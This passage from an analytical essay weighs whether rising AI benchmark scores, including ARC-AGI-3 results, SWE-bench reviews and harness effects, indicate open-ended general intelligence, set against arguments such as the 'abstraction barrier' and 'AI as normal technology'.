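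Even in programming, passing a benchmark's tests is easier than doing the job. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers of several software projects, after reviewing AI-written solutions to SWE-bench problems, would have rejected about half of those that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer would, so the study measures first drafts. The models it covers date from 2024 and 2025, but Hong's trial at Epoch AI, in which no model met the standard expected of an employee, suggests that a gap remained in late 2026.

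The gap might only mean that practical ability lags behind. In Naam's comparison, time horizons estimated from METR's scale were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work, a gap of about five doublings. If horizons on both kinds of task double every 3.6 months, the lag is about a year and a half. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it is about three years.

This calculation assumes that AI improves equally fast at both kinds of work. METR found similar growth rates in several fields in 2025, but it measured them with benchmarks too. If AI improves more slowly on work that is hard to score, the gap will widen and benchmark trends will become a worse guide to practical ability.

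### ARC-AGI and the ability to learn new skills

François Chollet raises a different objection to the usual tests, that a system can become very skilled through enormous amounts of training without becoming more intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the learner already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a student who masters a game in ten lessons is more intelligent than one who needs a hundred, even if they end up equally good.

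Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this efficiency. They require only basic notions such as objects and counting, not language or specialist facts. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to find out by trial and error what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it needs.

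The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, paid about 500 members of the public to play the games and set a human standard. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. This median leaves out players who gave up, so matching it is somewhat harder than matching a typical person but much easier than matching the best player.

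AI went from near-zero scores to this standard within months. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
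| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The number of actions is even more relevant to Chollet's definition than the scores. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has inferred how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

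Part of the jump came from how the foundation ran the test. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, so its low score on simple games puzzled OpenAI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness did not let the model keep its earlier reasoning. When OpenAI retained that reasoning and condensed long histories, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

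The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings because they are available to all users and OpenAI had not developed them for the test. He still ruled out harnesses made specifically for the benchmark. The foundation now publishes results both with its standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model writes, and with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning.

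Keeping GPT-6 Astra's reasoning raised its score more than increasing how much it reasoned. With the adapter, which keeps the reasoning, it scored 96.7% on the lowest reasoning setting and 98.6% on the highest. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% and 62.7% on the same settings. Benchmarks therefore sometimes understate what a model can do, because a low score can reflect a poor memory setup more than an inability to learn.

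Specialised harnesses had an even larger effect. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three systems that reached 99–100% on the public games in July, when the best verified score was about 30%. One of them has a coding agent write a working copy of the game in Python, check it and use it to plan its moves. The harness's designers supplied much of that strategy. Continual Harness, which rewrites its own strategy, memory and skills as it plays, had reached only 20.5% a month earlier. The comparison is rough because the systems may have used different models, but it doesn't suggest that self-evolution was the quickest way to a high score.

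Leaks are a concern here too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition, warns that companies' systems have been exposed to some test tasks during official scoring. It also reports that a Google model used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning without being told it, which suggests the model had seen similar tasks in training.

The 2026 competition avoided the first problem, leaked answers, by using private tasks and running every entry offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose to 91.25%, from 24.03% the previous year, and that the best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. Leaks therefore can't explain the progress, though practice on similar tasks might explain some of it.

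One of the entries learned during the test by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 system based on an open model that ran on a single graphics card. The system tried a few actions at a time and saved the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any useful scripts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, which is consistent with agents improving more through better engineering than through a single breakthrough in learning.

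These results weaken Chollet's objection considerably. Aguilera Briones found that AI did not qualify as generally intelligent by Chollet's definition, but relied on the 24% result from 2025. Doubt remains about prior experience, because counting actions shows how much a model learns from a game once it starts playing, but not how many similar games it played in training. People also bring experience, including of video games, and nobody has a good way to compare theirs with a model's.

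The foundation doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI either. It points out that the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It is now looking for ways to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. ARC-AGI-3 shows that AI can quickly learn a closed system that someone else designed, but it doesn't test the separate ability to decide which problems are worth solving.

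### Can a system trained on human concepts form new ones?

Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible limit on even fast learners. Current models learn mainly from text and other human products, in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. If models can only recombine these concepts, their advantage over people might be limited to speed and memory. Alexander Lerchner, one of the researchers, proposed this "abstraction barrier". He argues that computation alone can't discover basic concepts, because an agent with experiences must first connect symbols to physical reality.

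They illustrate the idea with a thought experiment in which a company trains a modern model on as much text as today, but all of it reflects pre-Newtonian science. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus or the concept of electromagnetism. On this view, AI is topping benchmarks so quickly because it is mastering what people already know, and it won't necessarily move beyond human understanding as fast.

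The example is less decisive than it seems, because people before Newton couldn't have worked out general relativity either. The theory took more than two centuries of experiments, new instruments and new mathematics. A fair test would let the model make observations and build on its own results, as scientists did.

AI's recent mathematical results are some evidence that the barrier, if there is one, doesn't confine AI to what people already believe. The proof about matrix multiplication, for example, contradicted what many experts had expected, and a system that could only repeat or average human opinion would not have found it.

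But people had posed the question and defined the terms. A proof can be new and still use only familiar concepts. It would be stronger evidence if an AI invented a concept that mathematicians then found useful for their own problems, as they have found groups and complex numbers useful. An AI working in mathematics also avoids the hardest part of the barrier, extracting concepts from raw observations, because mathematical objects are symbols from the start.

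AlphaZero shows that a machine can form concepts unfamiliar to humans in at least one setting, chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for patterns that influence its play but rarely appear in human chess. After seeing positions that illustrate these patterns, four grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. Its play was therefore both novel to expert observers and learnable by them, as the definition of open-endedness requires.

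AlphaZero, however, learned only from games against itself. This supports Genewein and colleagues' suggestion that learning by interaction might overcome the barrier, but it is weak evidence about models that learn mostly from human text. Leading language models now learn both from human text and by interaction, so it is uncertain how far the barrier applies to them.

Even an AI that forms new concepts about nature has to test them in experiments, so Genewein and colleagues conclude that this could limit improvement to the pace of experimental science. They think that many copies of a human-level AI might still reach superintelligence.

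### "AI as normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for reasons that concern society more than the models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They distinguish improving AI methods from building useful products with them and from getting people and organisations to change how they work. Benchmarks mostly measure the first. For example, GPT-4's high score on the US bar exam showed very little about whether it could practise law, because a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions.

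The last stage tends to be slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm, safety rules slow adoption further, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that high intelligence alone would bring much power. People today can do far more than their ancestors because they have better tools and institutions, although their brains are about the same. People who use AI as a tool would also become more capable, so an AI working alone might not get far ahead of them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. They think chance and limited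 information, more than a lack of intelligence, make such tasks difficult.

This argument is more about AI's effects than its abilities. An AI could outperform people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so meet most definitions of superintelligence, even if hospitals and courts hardly used it. Slow adoption affects whether self-evolving agents could reach superintelligence mainly if it deprives AI of the experience or money it needs to improve.

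AI companies are the clearest exception. They adopted their own tools within months, and AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. If AI research is the decisive application, slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't necessarily delay progress. Falling costs should also speed up adoption in other fields. At the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Legal and organisational obstacles would remain, but people would have a stronger reason to overcome them.

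In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several AI 2027 authors. They all expected that existing benchmarks would soon stop distinguishing between models, while AI might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. This largely happened over the following year. They also agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, but that strong AGI would not be one if it arrived in the near future. Their remaining disagreement is therefore largely about whether strong AGI is coming soon, which slow adoption in the past can't settle.

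### The case for extrapolating

Those who think benchmark gains point to open-ended general intelligence can note that scores on different tests tend to rise together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of dozens of open models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the differences between models. Similarly, psychologists found long ago that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

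The ARC-AGI results fit this pattern. Of the models in ARC Prize's list, 19 have scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Their rankings on the two tests have a correlation of about 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. The tests differ a good deal, since ARC-AGI-2 requires working out a rule from examples and ARC-AGI-3 requires exploring a game.

However, a model can rank well on both tests and still score far lower on one than the other. Inkling 2 Small solves over 80% of ARC-AGI-2 but under 3% of ARC-AGI-3. All eight models that score below 80% on ARC-AGI-2 score about 10% or less on ARC-AGI-3. Performance on one test predicts which models will lead on the next, but not how high they will score.

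A common factor in the scores also doesn't have to be a general ability. Companies with more money train larger models on more data and add special training for many fields at once, which would raise all the scores together even if each field required separate work. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialisation to win for a similar reason, because a system that concentrates its resources on fewer tasks can usually improve more at them. If the gains come from field-by-field training, they should be smallest where companies haven't trained their models. Consistent with this, gains in the experiments on self-evolving agents usually shrank on unfamiliar tasks.

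The second argument for extrapolating is that many supposed limits did not last. As recently as November 2025, ARC Prize wrote that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery, a claim that is hard to defend after AI's mathematical results of 2026. The foundation's prediction about efficient learning failed within six months of the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Genewein and colleagues list several weaknesses that might be fundamental, including invented facts and poor handling of uncertainty, but add that all have lessened somewhat in newer models.

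This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will never do a particular thing. It is weaker evidence that no limits remain, because people notice when AI passes a test it was predicted to fail, but its continued failure at something rarely makes the news. Optimists have also been wrong, as Good was in thinking that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century. Most of the supposed limits that AI has passed were on tasks with a clear measure of success.

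Trends in computing power give the extrapolation some support that doesn't depend on any single test. Genewein and colleagues note that performance has followed predictable curves as computing power increased, at least over a limited range. Even if each equal gain required ten times as much effective compute as the last, AI would make one such gain a year for as long as effective compute kept growing tenfold annually. But these curves eventually flatten, and some have broken down earlier than expected. They also describe performance only on the measured tasks, so they can't show whether unmeasured abilities are improving too.

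The strongest argument for the thesis doesn't depend on general ability rising evenly, because AI that excels only at AI research could help design systems that are better at everything else. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that if today's neural networks prove insufficient for general intelligence, AI that falls well short of it could still speed up the search for something better.

This works only if AI research doesn't require the abilities that AI lacks. It clearly doesn't require cooking skills, but it probably does require good judgement about which experiments to run, and current models are still weak at that. The most informative evidence would therefore come from an AI that chooses its own research questions, with no known answers or automatic scoring, and produces results that experts later find useful. Higher benchmark scores would be much less informative, particularly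 now that the best models have reached 100% on a test designed to expose what they could not do.
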